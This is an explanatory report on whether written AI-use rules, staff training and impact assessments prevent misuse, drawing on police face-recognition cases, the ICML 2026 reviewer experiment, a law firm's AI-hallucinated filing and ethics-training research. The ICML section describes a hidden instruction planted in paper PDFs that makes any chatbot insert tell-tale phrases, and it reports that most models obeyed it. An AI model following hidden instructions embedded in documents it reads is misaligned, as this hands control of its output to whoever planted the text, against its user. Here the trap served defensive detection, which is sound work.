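# Do internal policies and staff training prevent AI misuse inside organizations?

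## What organizations promise and how the promise is supposed to work

Staff misuse AI when they use it in a way that breaks the law, a professional duty or their organization's rules, whether deliberately or through carelessness. The deployer is the organization that uses the AI system in its work, as distinct from the company that built it. A hospital whose doctors draft letters with a chatbot is a deployer, and so is a police force that pays for access to a face-recognition service.

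In one ordinary form of misuse, an employee pastes confidential data into a public chatbot, which runs on its maker's computers, and the data leave the employer's control. *Chat First, Worry Later* (Nirschl, Glas and colleagues, 2026) describes medical staff in several Australian hospitals who did this with patient data, without the patients' consent, to write clinical reports. In another, a lawyer or consultant submits text from a chatbot without checking it, and a court or client receives an invented reference as fact. Police officers can also misuse facial recognition by searching for a face with no investigation to justify it. An officer in Evansville, Indiana, did this with Clearview AI, which matches an uploaded photo against billions of stored images and links to where they appear online (Smalley, *Indiana cop who used Clearview AI facial recognition tech for personal reasons*).

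Many employees are in a position to do such things. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* page, which tracks a random sample of US employees, reported that in August 2026, 53% used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week, and 16% daily. Daily use reached 44% in technology and 29% in finance. Since 49% said that their organization had integrated AI into its practices, at least 4% of employees use AI at work without reporting that their employer has introduced any. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that frequent users say they now spend less time searching and writing, the tasks in which an unchecked answer most easily ends up in a finished document.

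When a case of misuse becomes public, the organization using the AI tends to promise new guidelines, staff training and an impact assessment. An impact assessment, written before a system goes into use, analyzes whom the system could harm and how the organization will limit the harm. Regulators ask for similar things. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, looked at police use of face recognition and called for senior oversight, training, clear staff roles and better records, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*. In Australia, the privacy commissioner of New South Wales responded to a breach at a state agency by reminding agencies of their duty to make staff and contractors follow the guidelines on AI. Personal and sensitive information "must never be entered into public platforms", the commissioner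 said in the Information and Privacy Commission NSW's *Statement relating to the NSW Reconstruction Authority data breach* (2025).

A remedial undertaking is a promise about future conduct, binding or not, that an organization makes to a regulator, prosecutor or court after a violation. Whether organizations keep these promises is a separate question from whether the promised measures work. The measures usually become part of a compliance program, which is the set of rules, training, reporting channels, monitoring and discipline an organization uses to try to keep its staff within the law.

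Organizations have reasons to run a compliance program that have little to do with its effect on conduct. In 1991 the US Sentencing Commission, whose guidelines federal judges must take into account, gave firms a strong financial incentive to have an effective program. *In Search of Effective Ethics & Compliance Programs* (Stucke, 2014) notes that one association of compliance officers then grew from 19 members to more than 1,200 in twenty years, while illegal and unethical corporate conduct remained "pervasive". This does not prove that the programs failed, since nobody knows how much misconduct there would have been without them. But it does explain a standing suspicion of cosmetic compliance, meaning programs that exist on paper and change little in conduct. A firm may settle for such a program if it gains from one that looks effective and a court or agency must judge it from outside.

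### From a rule to an avoided violation

A rule, a course or an assessment prevents a violation only if some member of staff acts differently because of it. Take a rule against putting client data into a public chatbot, and an employee with a deadline and a client's file open on the screen. The rule works through a chain of conditions. The employee must:

1. know that the rule exists;
2. understand how it applies, for instance that a file without names can still identify a client;
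3. want to follow it;
4. be able to get the work done while following it;
5. expect that somebody would notice a breach;
6. expect a consequence if somebody did.

The early steps do fail in practice. UK police inspectors reported in November 2026 that some investigators "didn't know" that a face match is intelligence (a lead that needs further checks), not evidence. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarizes the Guardian's account, adds that some users uploaded blurred images or images with several faces. An officer who does not know what a match means cannot apply a rule about it, however willing. Training could plausibly fix this kind of failure.

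Evansville is a different case. In *EPD Chief Phillip Smith Accepts Officer Resignation for Misconduct* (2024), the Evansville Police Department explains that its written guidelines limited Clearview to official use and ruled out personal searches. The officer disguised searches of unrelated people by entering the case number of a real incident. Someone who didn't know the searches were forbidden would have had no reason to disguise them, so the officer almost certainly knew and understood the rule but did not want to follow it. Stucke points to a harder version of this problem in business, where price-fixing and bribery break the firm's code but bring it money, at least at first. There the employee's manager may not want the rule followed either.

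The fourth link is easy to overlook because it concerns the work more than the worker. If a rule takes away a tool that staff find useful, some will look for a way around it. Smalley mentions that after some police departments banned Clearview, officers sometimes asked colleagues in other jurisdictions to run the searches for them. An approved substitute ought to help, but it doesn't guarantee that staff will follow the rule. The acting head of CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, uploaded contracting documents marked "for official use only" to ChatGPT, according to officials quoted in a report collected by the AI Incident Database, a public archive of AI failures. The agency's parent department already had an in-house chatbot that keeps whatever staff type inside federal networks, according to TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT*. CISA replied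 that its acting head had permission to use ChatGPT under departmental controls, so it is unclear whether the uploads broke a rule.

The last two links matter most for staff who are reluctant to comply. People who fully accept a rule will follow it unwatched, but others will consider both the chance of being noticed and the penalty. The two multiply, so there is no deterrent if either is zero. In Evansville, the chief suspended the officer without pay for 21 days and recommended dismissal, and the officer resigned before the police merit commission decided. But the department found the searches only because it was renewing its subscription and wanted to know how many licenses it needed, so an officer in March 2024 could reasonably have judged the risk of discovery to be low.

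The usual remedies affect different links in this chain. Written guidelines affect the first link and support the last, since an employer can hardly discipline people for breaking an unwritten rule. Training affects what staff know and understand, and its designers often hope it will also change what staff want. Monitoring affects whether staff expect to be noticed, and discipline affects whether they expect a consequence. An impact assessment affects no link directly, because most staff never read it. It can prevent misuse only if its writers foresee a particular abuse and the organization then makes a change, such as providing a safer tool or scheduling regular audits of searches.

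A technical control is a limit built into the tools, such as a blocked website or a required check, that does not depend on staff remembering a rule. It can work without most of the chain, although an employee can often get around it with a personal phone. A deployer that promises only guidelines, training and an assessment has said little about detection and consequences, the two links that would have mattered most in Evansville.

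### Why effectiveness is hard to measure

The obvious test of a remedy is to count violations before and after it. The trouble is that organizations can count only the violations that somebody notices. The share of actual violations that someone notices and records is the detection rate, and it ties the two numbers together:

recorded violations = actual violations × detection rate

Suppose that the staff of a large deployer commit 200 violations in a year, and the organization detects 10% of them. Its records show 20. It then introduces a program with a course, a reporting line and regular audits. The next year staff commit 120 violations, and the organization detects 30%. Its records now show 36. Misuse has fallen by two fifths and the records have risen by four fifths, so anyone who reads only the records will conclude that the program made things worse. (The detection rate rose by 20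 percentage points, the plain difference between two percentages. It also tripled, which is why reports of such changes need to specify which measure they use.)

The same arithmetic can make a bad program look good. If there are still 200 violations, but a harsh new penalty frightens colleagues out of reporting one another and detection drops from 10% to 5%, recorded violations fall from 20 to 10. The organization can then announce that it has halved misuse, when it has only halved the share it detects.

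In May 2025 the ICO (2025), answering a freedom-of-information request, searched the breach reports it held from UK government departments for cases in which personal data had gone into an AI chatbot. It found none. Perhaps no official had done this, but the search could only find cases that a department had noticed, recognized as a breach and reported. The ICO also typically keeps such reports for only two years after it closes a case, and it does not track leaks of confidential government information that contains no personal data. A count of zero is therefore possible at any level of misuse if the detection rate is low enough.

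Organizations often learn of misuse by luck. Evansville learned of it through a license renewal. In Milwaukee, an investigation into a police officer's alleged misuse of a license-plate camera system began when a driver noticed in public records that someone had searched for the driver's plate many times, according to Biometric Update's *Milwaukee cops misuse of Flock ALPR undercuts case for facial recognition use*. At CISA, automatic sensors flagged the uploads, with several warnings in a single week. Comparing recorded misuse across these three bodies would therefore mostly show differences in how they discover it. Poor records lower the count further. In November 2026, New York City's Department of Investigation found that the police largely complied with the city law on publishing their surveillance policies but had gaps in training, oversight and record keeping for face recognition,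 according to The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*.

Organizations can get around this problem by auditing a random sample of AI uses, whether or not anyone has complained. If staff make 10,000 searches a year and auditors find 6 improper ones in a random 500, the best estimate for the year is 120. But auditors miss violations that look legitimate, such as an improper search logged under a genuine case number. Small samples also give imprecise estimates. If the true number had stayed at 200 rather than falling to 120, auditors would find ten improper searches on average, but about one time in eight they would find six or fewer by chance. An organization therefore needs to check many searches to detect even a large improvement.

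Comparing organizations that have AI policies with those that don't can mislead because of selection effects, which are differences between groups that come from who joined them rather than from anything done to them. Organizations with careful managers may write AI policies early, and because they would have had less misuse anyway, the policies look more effective than they are. Organizations that have just had a scandal also write policies, which makes the policies look worse. The same problem occurs inside a firm when a course is voluntary and conscientious employees sign up first.

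A study's choice of outcome matters as much as its choice of comparison group. Researchers can measure knowledge (does the employee know that client data must stay out of public chatbots?), attitudes (does the employee think the rule is sensible?), intentions (would the employee obey it next week?) and conduct (did the employee put client data into a chatbot?). Only conduct shows whether misuse occurred, which is what the regulator wants to know. The other three are easier to measure, because a questionnaire at the end of a course is enough, but they are less direct evidence, since someone who broke the guidelines, such as the Evansville officer, might well have passed a quiz on them.

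### Which evidence deserves more weight

The best evidence on whether a remedy changes conduct comes from a randomized experiment, which assigns people to treatment or comparison by chance so that researchers can credit later differences to the treatment. An employer might draw lots to decide which branches take a course this year and which take it next year. Careful and careless branches would then be split roughly equally between the two groups, which removes selection effects but not differences in detection. If the course also teaches staff to report violations, the trained branches will record more of them, and the comparison will be misleading unless researchers measure conduct the same way in both groups. Even a well-randomized experiment provides only weak evidence about misuse if it ends with a quiz, because a quiz measures what staff know.

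In a natural experiment, an event outside the control of the people studied sorts them into groups. A law may take effect in one state but not in its neighbor, or a firm may roll out a tool office by office in an order it chose for reasons unrelated to the outcome being studied. The comparison fails if the order was related to that outcome, for example because head office began with the branches that worried it most.

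A comparison of firms with and without a given safeguard is weaker evidence. Researchers can adjust for size, industry and country, but not for factors they haven't measured. How seriously managers take the law is hard to measure, and it is likely to affect both which safeguards a firm adopts and how much misuse occurs.

Surveys that ask staff about their own knowledge or behavior have a further problem. People who broke a rule on purpose have reason to deny it, and people who broke it carelessly may not know they did. Nirschl and colleagues surveyed 224 people in Europe who used ChatGPT for work, apparently in early 2024. Those whose organizations had policies on generative AI knew more about how ChatGPT stores and processes data, although knowledge was low overall. Nirschl and colleagues write that policies "significantly enhance" proficiency, but a single survey cannot establish that,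 since organizations that handle sensitive data may both write policies and hire people who already know about privacy. The sample also excluded anyone whom a policy had persuaded not to use ChatGPT at work. The survey measured how often and for how many purposes people used ChatGPT, but not whether they pasted in something they should not have.

A single case is the weakest kind of evidence. The Evansville case is enough to refute the claim that a clear written rule prevents misuse by itself. Its details also suggest two signs of misuse to look for in other officers: heavy use with little work to show for it, and photos from social media where investigators would normally have camera footage. But the case can't show how often rules prevent misuse, because nobody knows how many of that officer's colleagues thought of looking up a neighbor, remembered the guidelines and decided not to.

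## Written rules on AI use and what staff do under them

Nobody could count the Evansville officers who remembered the rule and obeyed it. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the largest in its field, came closer to such a count in spring 2026 by randomly assigning some of its reviewers to one of two AI rules. That year's conference had 17,886 reviewers for 24,661 papers. Reviewers read unpublished papers closely and write assessments of them. The work is slow and confidential and affects other people's careers, and a chatbot can produce a plausible review in a minute.

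*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. (LLMs, or large language models, are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.) Several of the researchers also ran the conference, which gave them the data and some stake in the outcome. Reviewers are not employees, so ICML can't fire them, but it can reject their own papers, which is a serious penalty for a researcher.

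### The ban and the permissive rule

ICML banned reviewers from using LLMs in 2025, then wrote two rules for 2026. The conservative rule banned LLM use at any stage, and ICML's policy page made an exception only for inadvertent use through tools such as web search and grammar checkers. The permissive rule let reviewers use an LLM to understand the paper and related work, and to polish a review they had written themselves. They could not use it to assess the paper, list strengths and weaknesses, suggest questions or draft the review.

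Authors and reviewers then stated their preferences. Authors insisted on the ban for 29% of the papers in the main track, which covers new research, and accepted either rule for the rest. Of the 16,824 reviewers surveyed, 16% preferred the ban, 34% preferred the permissive rule and 50% would accept either. The organizers gave each reviewer a single rule for all papers, displayed it in the reviewing system and repeated it on every paper. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026), the organizers' own account, reports that no reviewer who strongly preferred the permissive rule was assigned the ban.

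The reviewers saw a reminder of the rule each time they opened a paper, and most had asked for the rule or accepted it in advance. Few employers get this far in making staff aware of a rule and winning their agreement to it.

### What the hidden-text test caught

To catch reviewers who broke the ban, the organizers compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper. They then hid an instruction in the paper's PDF, invisible to a human reader, for any LLM to include both phrases in its review. A reviewer who uploaded the file to a chatbot and pasted in the answer would submit a review containing the two phrases. The chance of drawing any particular pair is below one in ten billion, so a coincidental match is very unlikely. A person also checked every flagged review, in case the reviewer had spotted the hidden text and was only mentioning it. The organizers estimated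 a 1 in 10,000 chance of even one false match among all the reviews under the ban.

The test flagged 795 reviews by 506 reviewers who were under the ban, and the organizers deleted those reviews. ICML requires some authors to review in return for having their own work considered. The organizers rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because they belonged to 398 of these required reviewers who had written flagged reviews. The test flagged more than half of the reviews by each of 51 people, and the organizers deleted all of their reviews and removed them from the reviewer pool.

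The flagged reviews were about 1.5% of the roughly 53,000 written under the ban. The same test flagged about 2.9% of the roughly 34,000 written under the permissive rule, where the organizers took no action. This difference doesn't show that the ban halved the crudest kind of use, because there was a large selection effect. Well over four fifths of the reviewers under the permissive rule had asked for it, while most of those under the ban had either asked for the ban or had no preference.

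A flag also means different things in the two groups. Under the permissive rule, a reviewer was allowed to upload a paper, ask about its mathematics and later have the chatbot polish the finished review in the same conversation. The hidden instruction might have made the chatbot add the two phrases while polishing. The same conduct was a violation for reviewers under the ban.

Both percentages are far below the real rate of use, because the test detects only one careless way of using a chatbot. The reviewer must upload the PDF, the model must follow the hidden instruction, and the reviewer must paste in the output without removing the phrases. In the organizers' trials, most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time. The test can't detect someone who asks a chatbot for criticisms and rewrites them. The method was also public for almost the whole review period, so a rule-breaker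 who knew about it could avoid it. Agarwal and colleagues concede that it may catch only "the most egregious and careless uses".

The test caught 506 of the roughly 11,000 reviewers who worked under the ban, or nearly 5%. Kim and colleagues later ran an anonymous survey that excluded people already caught, and 22.5% of respondents who had worked under the ban reported using an LLM. If those respondents were truthful and typical, about a quarter of all reviewers under the ban broke it, and the test caught roughly one rule-breaker in six. If some respondents hid their use, it caught a smaller share.

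### The comparison that chance decided

The organizers randomized twice, and only one of the two draws tests what a rule does to the person under it.

The organizers first took the 16,877 papers whose authors accepted either rule, moved a random 10% (1,686) to the ban, and left 15,191 under the permissive rule. Random assignment made the two groups of papers comparable, but their reviewers differed. The papers moved to the ban went only to reviewers under the ban, while the others went to a mixture that included many people who had asked to use LLMs. This is a fair test of how a ban affects a paper's prospects, and the effect was almost zero. The acceptance rate was 27.0% under the ban and 26.5% otherwise, and average scores were practically identical. Reviews were about 7% longer under the permissive rule.

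The organizers randomly assigned 1,008 reviewers to the ban and 912 to the permissive rule. All of them were willing to work under either rule, and all their assigned papers allowed either. Kim and colleagues then ran 500 reviews from each group through Pangram, a program that classifies text as human-written, AI-generated or mixed. Pangram classed 51.8% of the reviews under the ban as AI-generated or mixed, against 64.6% under the permissive rule. The share was 12.8 percentage points, or about a fifth, lower under the ban. Given sampling error, the true difference could be roughly 7 to 19 points.

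The ban changed what people did, but about half of the reviews still showed signs of AI, even though the reviewers had agreed to the rule, saw constant reminders of it and risked losing their own papers.

If Pangram's errors were equally common in both groups, they would obscure the difference between the groups, not create it. But they may not be equally common, because reviewers under the ban had a reason to disguise AI text, and successful disguise would make the ban look more effective than it was. The 12.8 points may also understate the ban's effect. Pangram examines only the text, so it misses reviewers who used a chatbot to understand the paper and then wrote the review themselves. The ban forbade this and the permissive rule allowed it, so the figure leaves out any reduction the ban achieved in that kind of use. The 51.8% is not a violation rate, since some of those reviewers may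 have used only a grammar checker, which the ban tolerated.

The experiment can't show whether having an AI rule works better than having none, because it compares a ban with a narrower set of prohibitions and has no group without a rule. The ban also came with a trap and a penalty, so the effect of its wording can't be separated from the effect of the threat. The draw left out the third of reviewers who preferred to use LLMs, whereas a workplace ban applies to enthusiasts too, and they might well obey it less.

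### What people report about themselves

Kim and colleagues surveyed reviewers and other committee members in July 2026, two months after the conference announced its decisions. They received 1,486 answers, including 1,311 from reviewers, or about 7% of all reviewers. To estimate how many people had broken a rule, they asked whether respondents had used an LLM and for which tasks, then compared the answers with the rule each person had worked under. This design is better than asking directly about violations because it also finds people who broke the rule without realizing it.

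Under the ban, 165 of 732 respondents (22.5%) reported using an LLM. Under the permissive rule, 155 of 425 (36.5%) reported at least one use that the rule expressly prohibited. About a quarter used an LLM to come up with feedback or questions, 16% to draft an outline or part of the review, and 15% to identify the paper's strengths or weaknesses. Reviewers who had won ICML's top award for good reviewing were overrepresented, but adjusting for this barely changed either figure.

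The experiment and the survey produce three pairs of numbers that are easy to mix up:

| Measure | Under the ban | Under the permissive rule | Did chance form the groups? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews flagged by the hidden-text test | 1.5% of about 53,000 | 2.9% of about 34,000 | No |
| Reviews that Pangram classed as human-written | 48.2% of 500 | 35.4% of 500 | Yes |
| Survey respondents reporting a use that their rule forbade | 22.5% of 732 | 36.5% of 425 | No |

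Only 22.5% of reviewers under the ban reported using an LLM, yet Pangram flagged about half of the reviews under the ban as partly machine-written. Rule-breakers may have skipped the survey or answered it untruthfully, Pangram may have mistaken human text or light grammar correction for AI writing, or both. The true figure probably lies between the two, and even the lower one is many times the rate in the hidden-text test.

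In answer to a separate question, some reviewers who had used an LLM acknowledged that their use was inappropriate or borderline. They gave two main reasons, an excessive workload and uncertainty about how the policy applied. Of the 609 reviewers who explained why they had not used an LLM, 62% mentioned the policy. These are self-reported motives, but they are some evidence that a written rule restrains many people who would never come to an investigator's attention.

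Evidence from ordinary workplaces is thinner. Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of 48,340 people by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm. Roughly half of the employees surveyed reported using AI in ways that violate their organization's policy, and over half reported concealing their AI use and presenting its output as their own work. The survey's size and the university's involvement make it more credible, but KPMG advises companies on managing AI, so it benefits if the subject seems urgent. The finding on violations also counts anyone who admitted to any violation, which could range from rewording an email in an unapproved chatbot to uploading a client's accounts. It doesn't show how often people broke the rules or whether they knew at the time that they were doing so.

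Companies that sell monitoring or blocking software also publish figures on this subject, but these deserve much less weight. The sellers benefit from large numbers, and their data often come from their own customers, who may have bought the product because they already suspected a problem, or from online panels whose members choose to take part. They may also define a violation very broadly. If a vendor counts every visit to an unapproved chatbot as a leak risk, an employee who rewrites a public press release counts the same as one who pastes in a medical file. Readers can't separate the two cases without the questionnaire or the counting rule.

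### Whether a policy informs people or reassures them

Nirschl and colleagues surveyed 224 people who used ChatGPT at work and found better knowledge among those with a policy. The survey is also a rare source on what else is associated with having a policy. The data date from about the start of 2024, when OpenAI's ChatGPT plan for large organizations had been on sale for five months. The researchers did not record which version of ChatGPT people used, so the results can't be separated into staff on protected company accounts and staff on free personal ones.

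Nirschl and colleagues found that 103 participants worked under some policy on generative AI, while 121 had none or did not know of one. The most common policy, reported by 47 people, required them to remove identifying details before entering data. Only 12 had to complete training or an awareness course before using the tool. Participants judged eleven statements about how ChatGPT handles data. Those with a policy got 39% right and those without got 34%. The difference is statistically significant but amounts to about half a question. Nine in ten of all participants did not recognize as false the statement that OpenAI's privacy policy guarantees the removal of identifying details from personal information. People who believe that statement may see little harm in entering a patient's name.

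People with a policy also used ChatGPT for more purposes, an average of 3.3 compared with 2.7 for people without one, but they did not use it more often. Nirschl and colleagues conclude that policies encourage more varied use by giving people a framework for it. The reverse could equally be true, since an organization whose staff already use ChatGPT for many things has more reason to write a policy.

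Among participants without a policy, those who worried more about privacy used ChatGPT less often and for fewer purposes. The correlations were −0.23 and −0.26, on a scale where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. Among participants with a policy, the correlations were close to zero, at −0.01 and −0.09. Nirschl and colleagues' interpretation is that people without guidance rely on their own judgment, while people with a policy rely on the policy instead. If so, a policy may have an effect that the people who wrote it don't expect, because a worried employee who would have avoided the chatbot may take the existence of official rules as permission to use it.

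The evidence for this is weak. A correlation that is significant in one group but not in another does not show that the groups differ. A direct comparison of the published correlations shows that chance alone would produce a gap this large about 10% of the time for frequency of use and about 20% of the time for number of purposes. The idea is plausible but needs a larger study, preferably one that also measures what people type into AI tools.

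### Unclear rules and approved tools

ICML's permissive rule shows how hard it is to specify which tasks reviewers may use an LLM for. The rule allowed reviewers to use an LLM for help in understanding a paper. Its list of prohibited uses included judging the paper but not summarizing it, and ICML forbade asking for a summary only in an appendix of examples. A reviewer who read only the main rule could have broken it in good faith. The rule did not mention other common uses. About 41% of respondents under the permissive rule had used an LLM to check a paper's technical correctness, and 23% had used one to expand notes into full text. A larger share of respondents reported breaking the permissive rule than the ban. This may mean that a more detailed rule is harder to follow, or only that the people who chose the permissive rule were keener on LLMs.

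Rules that draw finer distinctions are also harder to enforce. Kim and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Saha and colleagues ran five AI-text detectors on 50,156 reviews. The detectors often labeled reviews as LLM-written when people had written them and only used an LLM to polish them. An organization that allows polishing but forbids drafting with an LLM therefore can't rely on such software to tell the two apart. At a large conference, even a low error rate would produce hundreds of false accusations.

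Universities have written similar rules for students. *Wording Matters* (Mehreen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) draws on 694 documents on generative AI from 101 US universities. The typical university had issued six, from four different offices, so a student might have to consult several to work out what is allowed. Interviews with 20 students and 20 faculty members about nine rules that recur in the documents found that wording affects candor. A rule that passing off AI-generated content as one's own is academic dishonesty can lead students to hide their use for fear of scrutiny, while a rule that students are accountable for any inaccurate or biased content can encourage them to take responsibility and be open about it. The study did not measure whether the accountability wording reduced misuse. Still, the finding suggests a problem for employers who rely on staff to report mistakes, since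 a threatening rule may reduce misuse or only the reports of it.

Kim and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Wagman, Dearing and Chetty, in which staff at a science organization preferred a commercial chatbot to the approved internal tools and had an inconsistent understanding of the policy requirements. Similarly, the acting head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA used ChatGPT although the agency's parent department had its own chatbot. Providing an approved tool leaves staff with one less excuse for using others, but the tool must be good enough that they would choose it anyway.

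Only 16% of the tools named by ICML reviewers who specified their type of LLM account were enterprise or university versions. Survey respondents repeatedly suggested that the conference provide its own vetted LLM and log its use, which would protect unpublished papers and let organizers see what reviewers ask for. Kim and colleagues favor trying this but warn that it would not ensure that reviewers use only the provided tool. The Regensburg team similarly expects that blocking ChatGPT would push employees toward other chatbots that their employer has vetted even less. Both predictions are sensible, but none of these studies compares staff who received an approved tool with similar staff who did not, so how much misuse such a tool prevents remains unknown.

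### A firm with rules, training and a second check

On April 9, 2026, Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the most prestigious US law firms, filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy court for the liquidators of companies in the Prince Group. US prosecutors have accused the group's chairman of running forced-labor scam compounds in Cambodia. A court in the British Virgin Islands had appointed the liquidators, who needed American help to trace assets.

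Nine days later the firm wrote to Chief Judge Martin Glenn to apologize. The motion contained AI hallucinations, which are invented or misquoted sources that a chatbot presents as real, and other errors that appeared to be at least partly human. The firm had learned of them from Boies Schiller Flexner, a law firm on the other side of the case. According to the ABA Journal's *Elite Wall Street law firm apologizes for error-laden motion created by AI*, the three-page list of corrections covered about three dozen errors, some clerical. One correction removed a passage that quoted the bankruptcy code as allowing relief "on an ex parte basis", meaning without notice to the other side. The opposing companies had objected that the code contains no such permission. The firm did not specify which errors came from AI, so a person may have made this one.

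In its letter, Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) explained that it already required lawyers to complete two training modules before getting access to generative AI, and that it tracks and verifies completion. The training repeatedly covers invented citations and includes the instruction to "trust nothing and verify everything". The firm's manual requires lawyers to check every answer and case citation independently, and failing to do so violates firm policy. The firm also has a separate process for reviewing legal citations, whether a person or AI produced them, but that review missed both the invented citations and the human errors.

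The firm had a clear rule, compulsory training tied to access and a second reviewer, which is more than many organizations promise after a scandal, but the errors still reached a judge. It then reviewed the episode, rechecked every filing in the case and considered whether to strengthen its training and review, two of the safeguards that had just failed.

The court did not penalize the client for the mistake. The firm filed a corrected motion, which Judge Glenn granted in *Memorandum Opinion Granting Provisional Relief*. By April 22, four days after the apology, he had allowed the liquidators to start gathering information in the United States, according to Law360's *Prince Global Holdings Limited* (2026). On June 11 the court formally recognized the foreign proceedings, and Sullivan & Cromwell was still presenting the liquidators as its clients in July, in *S&C Represents Joint Provisional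 Liquidators of Prince Group in Global Recovery Efforts* (2026).

Almost everything known about the firm's safeguards comes from its own letter of apology to a judge, which gave it good reason to describe its rules as "clear and rigorous". The letter omits details that would be most useful to other organizations. It does not identify the tool, so it is unclear whether the person used the firm's controlled access, which required training, or an ordinary chatbot in a browser. Either the training did not prevent the misuse, or the training requirement was easy to bypass. The firm also did not explain why its citation review missed invented cases, which an outsider would expect to be among the easier errors to find, since a search for the case turns up nothing.

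Second readers have missed such errors elsewhere. Boies Schiller, which caught its opponent's mistakes, had made a similar one earlier in 2026, according to Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case*. A lawyer at its co-counsel's firm in a proposed class action against Amazon had used generative AI, and Boies Schiller did not notice the invented material before filing.

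The New York case shows that a rule, tracked training and a review process are not sufficient to prevent misuse, but it doesn't show how often they prevent it. Suppose that chatbots put invented citations into 50 of a firm's drafts in a year, and trained lawyers and reviewers remove them from 49. One motion with invented citations reaches a court, even though the safeguards worked 98% of the time. If instead only one draft all year contained an invented citation and nobody noticed it, the public would see the same single failure, but the safeguards would have caught nothing. Telling these firms apart requires knowing how many bad drafts each one caught internally, and Sullivan & Cromwell did not disclose that.

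*Sullivan & Cromwell Legal Snafu Shreds AI's Hype* (Mukunda, 2026) cites a database of AI errors in court filings that grew from about 90 entries to 1,333 in a year, many of them from people representing themselves and from small firms. More lawyers were using AI, and more judges and opponents knew what to look for, so the rise reflects changes in both misuse and detection. Court filings are also unusually easy to police, because an opposing lawyer has the skill and a strong motive to check every citation. A consultant's report or a doctor's letter seldom has such a reader, so the same error there could go unrecorded for years.

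## Ethics and compliance training

Sullivan & Cromwell could tell the judge that it tracks whether its lawyers complete their AI training. Completion records are the easiest evidence of training for an employer to produce, but they show only that staff attended. Business schools, laboratories and financial firms taught ethics long before chatbots, and researchers have tried to measure whether that teaching changed conduct.

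### Four levels at which to judge a course

In 1959 Donald Kirkpatrick, an American professor who studied courses for supervisors, proposed four levels of evaluation that trainers still use:

1. reaction: whether trainees liked the course and thought it useful;
2. learning: whether they know more, or reason better, on a test;
3. behavior: whether they act differently at work;
4. results: whether the organization has fewer violations, complaints or losses.

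Suppose a hospital trains its doctors to keep patient data out of public chatbots. At the first level, the doctors fill in a satisfaction form, and at the second, they pass a quiz. At the third, they stop pasting patient notes into chatbots, and at the fourth, the hospital has fewer leaks. Knowledge, attitudes and intentions all belong to the second level.

Turner, Watts and colleagues, in *How Did You Like This Course?*, examined 381 ethics training sessions and write that evaluators most often rely on trainees' reactions, the bottom level of this list, although researchers know little about whether a well-liked course also teaches more. Steele, Mulhearn and colleagues (2016), in *How Do We Know What Works?*, reviewed how researchers had evaluated 380 ethics trainings across 243 studies. PRSB, the body that registers police officers in the Australian state of Victoria, summarizes what appears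 to be the same review and reports that the evaluations mostly measured reactions and did not measure outcomes for the organization at all.

Academic studies with before-and-after tests measure learning, the second level, and most stop there. Few check whether the learning lasts. *Effectiveness of medical ethics education* (Moreira, Teixeira and colleagues, 2021) found 26 quantitative studies of medical ethics teaching. Five were randomized, and eight tested participants again later.

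The effect of ethics training on behavior is hard to study, mostly for practical reasons. Instructors can give trainees a questionnaire during the session, but misconduct back at work is rare and hidden. Zachary Kowaleski, an accounting professor who studied financial advisers, told Insurance Journal's *Teaching Ethics* (2019) that a "key barrier has been difficulty observing both training and subsequent behavior". Security training is easier to evaluate because trainers can send staff a fake phishing email and count the clicks.

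In a survey by ECI (2017), an association for people who run ethics and compliance programs, practitioners said the most important aims of training were to change behavior and prevent misconduct, yet few used methods that achieve these aims. Most employees viewed the training favorably, but far fewer thought it applied to their work or taught them anything new. An employer that asked only whether employees liked the training would therefore have considered it a success.

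### The effect size d

Different studies use different tests, so researchers need a common unit to compare them. They usually choose d, which divides the gap between two average scores by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around the average:

d = (average of trained group − average of untrained group) / standard deviation

Suppose untrained staff average 60 points on an ethics test, with a standard deviation of about 10, so that about two thirds of them score between 50 and 70. If trained staff average 65, the difference is half a standard deviation (d = 0.5), and the typical trained employee outscores about 69% of untrained staff. That share is 58% at a d of 0.2 and 50% at a d of zero. Some studies compare the same people before and after a course, but d means much the same there.

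Gulseren and Turner (2019), in *Evidence Review of Business Ethics Interventions*, treat an effect size (d) below 0.3 as minimal, 0.3 to 0.7 as moderate and anything higher as large. These labels describe the size of the change in whatever the researchers measured, so a d of 0.5 on a bribery quiz does not mean that bribery fell by half, or at all.

### What the meta-analyses found

Four meta-analyses dominate the research on ethics training. Each averages the results of many studies and looks for features that go with larger or smaller effects.

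*A meta-analytic investigation of business ethics instruction* (Waples, Antes and colleagues, 2009) pooled 25 business ethics programs with 6,791 participants and concluded that the teaching had a "minimal impact". In the same year, Antes and a similar team pooled 26 ethics programs for scientists and called the overall effect modest. Watts and colleagues (2017) pooled 66 studies of ethics programs in the sciences, with 10,069 participants, and found a sizable effect that was larger in recent courses than in older ones. *What is Working, What is Not, and What We Need to Know* (Medeiros, Watts and colleagues, 2017) pooled studies of business ethics courses and workplace ethics training, mainly to find out which formats do better.

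| Meta-analysis | Programs covered | What the studies measured | Overall effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waples and colleagues | Business ethics | Moral reasoning, awareness, judgments, perceptions, and actions chosen on a test | Minimal |
| Antes and colleagues | Ethics in the sciences | Mainly sensitivity to ethical problems and decisions on a test | Modest |
| Watts and colleagues | Ethics in the sciences | Mainly reasoning, judgment, awareness and knowledge | Sizable, and growing over time |
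| Medeiros and colleagues | Business courses and workplace training | Decisions, reasoning and "behavior" (d = 0.46); attitudes and awareness (d = 0.16) | Small to moderate |

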